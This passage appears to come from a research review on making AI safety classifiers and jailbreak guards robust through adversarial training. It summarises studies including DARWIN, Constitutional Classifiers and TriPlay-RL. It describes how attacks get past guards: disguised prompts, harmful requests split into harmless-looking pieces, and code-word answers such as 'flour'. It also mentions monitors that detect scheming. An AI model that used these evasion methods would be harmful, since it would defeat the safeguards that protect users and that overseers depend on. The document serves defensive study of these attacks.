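Training doubled the effort an attacker needs, but it did not make failures rare. Someone with the tool could still find one every 26 minutes, or about 18 in an eight-hour day, compared with 37 before. The estimate without the tool is rough, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5 times.

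Some protection carried over between search methods. The classifier became harder to attack with the tool even before it had trained on any examples made with the tool. The remaining failures also seem to have been present in earlier versions, since examples that fooled the final classifier fooled those versions nearly as often.

On 100,033 newly sampled pieces of text, the first and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. The first rejected 25.5% of harmless text and the final one rejected 24.5%. Those rates would be far too high for many uses, but here the language model could write another continuation, and human raters found almost no loss of quality. With only two misses each, the test rules out a large loss of ordinary performance but can't detect a small change in either direction.

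Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, such as an injury that the text only implies. Ziegler and colleagues found more blatant failures with the same tool. A search is limited to what people think of trying, and as far as the published procedure shows, the contractors earned nothing extra for severe failures. They only needed text that they believed described an injury and that the classifier gave a low enough score.

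### An automated search on both sides of the boundary

Many chatbots have a separate classifier, or guard, that screens prompts for harmful requests. A jailbreak disguises such a request to get it past the guard or past the chatbot's own safety training. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, built an automated attacker that disguises prompts and trained a guard, DARWIN-Guard, against it. Each round works as follows:

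1. Take harmful and harmless prompts from existing datasets.
2. Disguise each prompt in up to 20 ways, and stop as soon as the current guard misclassifies it. If every attempt fails, keep the last one.
3. Have another language model discard any version that changes the task or the correct label.
4. Train the guard on the remaining disguised prompts together with the originals.

The loss gives equal weight to the original and disguised prompts, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' training on images. During training, the attacker's collection of disguises grows from 50 to 200, partly in response to the guard's latest errors.

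Disguising harmless prompts matters because a guard could otherwise learn that any odd format means danger. In each of the 20 rounds, 450 of the 500 training examples were harmless. When Qi and colleagues left these undisguised, the share of harmless prompts that the guard let through fell from 98.8% to 81.5% on a set of everyday practical questions, and from 80.0% to 59.0% on JBB-Benign, which tests for excessive refusals. Detection of harmful prompts rose, so a developer who looked only at detection would have picked the worse guard.

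The full method detected an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine public benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for the guard it started from and 89.0% for the best competitor. Its false alarm rate was close to zero on ordinary questions, 2.4% on the safe part of XSTest (another test for excessive refusals), and 20% on JBB-Benign. However, public benchmarks may overstate how well guards do in use. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that guards did worse on new prompts than on public ones, by at least 6.5 points.

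Four variants used the same number of training examples and the same budget:

| Source of the disguised prompts | Average detection |
|---|---|
| One fixed dataset, made by the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks on the current guard, 100 fixed disguises | 90.3% |
| New attacks on the current guard, 200 fixed disguises | 92.5% |
| Growing collection, without feedback from the guard | 91.7% |
| Growing collection, with feedback (full method) | 95.0% |

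Training on attacks against the current guard beat training on a ready-made dataset by 2.9 points, even though the attacker behind that dataset had the same 200 disguises. Doubling the number of disguises added 2.2 points, so attacking the current guard and searching more disguises both seem to help. None of the variants trained on randomly chosen disguises without looking for errors, which would have been the cleanest comparison with broad augmentation. The experiments also appear to use only one training run per method, so the smaller gaps could partly be chance.

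The researchers kept whole families of attack out of training, then tested the guard on 30 disguises from these families, combined with harmful requests that were also new to it. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the guard and 26% against the final one. The final success rate was 38% without feedback from the guard and 49% with a fixed collection of 50 disguises.

The training therefore carried over to unfamiliar attacks, although a quarter of them still worked. The test is also easier than facing a real opponent, because it used the same attack prompts against every guard and did not adapt them. Before the training, the guard detected 98.2% of the undisguised harmful prompts in HarmBench, one of the nine benchmarks, but the automated attacker, which could adapt, got past it on 99.7% of them with up to 60 tries per prompt.

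### When the classifier needs to see more

More training examples can't fix errors caused by missing information. Suppose a classifier reads only a chatbot's answers, and an attacker tells the chatbot to write "flour" whenever it means a dangerous substance. The answer may then be identical to a harmless one about baking, so the classifier has to treat both the same way.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a weakness of this kind in its own classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which took a broad approach. Its developers generated training text from written rules about what is allowed, augmented it, and added large pools of harmless text. One classifier checked the user's prompts and another checked the model's answers. Together they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

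Further testing exposed two general kinds of attack that got through. One splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless separately. The other gets the model to answer in terms that make sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by replacing the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the prompt. They reused the existing prompt classifier for this, with no special training.

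Testers then looked for high-risk failures, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The rate fell by slightly more than half, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four failures on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance.

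Besides the change in context, the new system also used a larger model to read the answers, needed 50% more computation, and protected a different version of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of Claude version matters much. Because of these differences, the experiment is weaker support for giving a classifier more context than the argument that it can't use information it never receives.

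The final system adds a simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations while it writes. This classifier takes almost no compute to run and tends to make different mistakes from a classifier that reads the text, so combining the two worked better than combining two text classifiers. It needed only about a quarter of the available training examples, and adding more did not improve it. The complete system had one high-risk failure in about 198,000 attempts and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

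### Does variety in the search help?

An automated search can settle on one trick, much as human writers do against a fixed model. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains an attacking language model and a defending one together. The full method scored 0.588 on a measure of diversity across 1,000 generated attacks. Removing a penalty for repetition lowered the score to 0.514, and removing the repeated rounds of training lowered it to 0.156. Without either, the attacker kept producing the same fixed templates. As in the study by Wallace and colleagues, training against a changing opponent seems to increase variety more than rewarding variety directly.

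More varied attacks can also produce a stronger defence. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) trains language models, rather than classifiers, to refuse harmful requests, and disturbs their internal activations during training to make refusal harder. Training against one targeted disturbance per round helped, but training against several different ones helped substantially more. A small, varied selection kept most of the benefit of the full set, which is reasonable evidence that variety mattered more than the number of disturbances.

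The evidence for adding varied datasets is weaker. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector for attacks hidden in prompts. An early version did well on data like its training set, but on a held-out set its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was only 0.46. Changing the training method on the same data raised F1 by 0.048, while removing some of the data sources from a later version lowered it by about 0.16. The paper concludes that variety was the key, but removing a source also removes examples, so these results don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

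*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) makes a more careful comparison between one guard trained with six additional datasets and six guards that each had one of them. A conversation counted as caught if any of the six guards flagged it. None of the additional datasets matched the test. Training one guard on all the data consistently improved its detection of scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims, but made no difference or made detection worse for other kinds of failure. The six guards are hard to match because they get six chances to catch each conversation, though their false alarms also add up.
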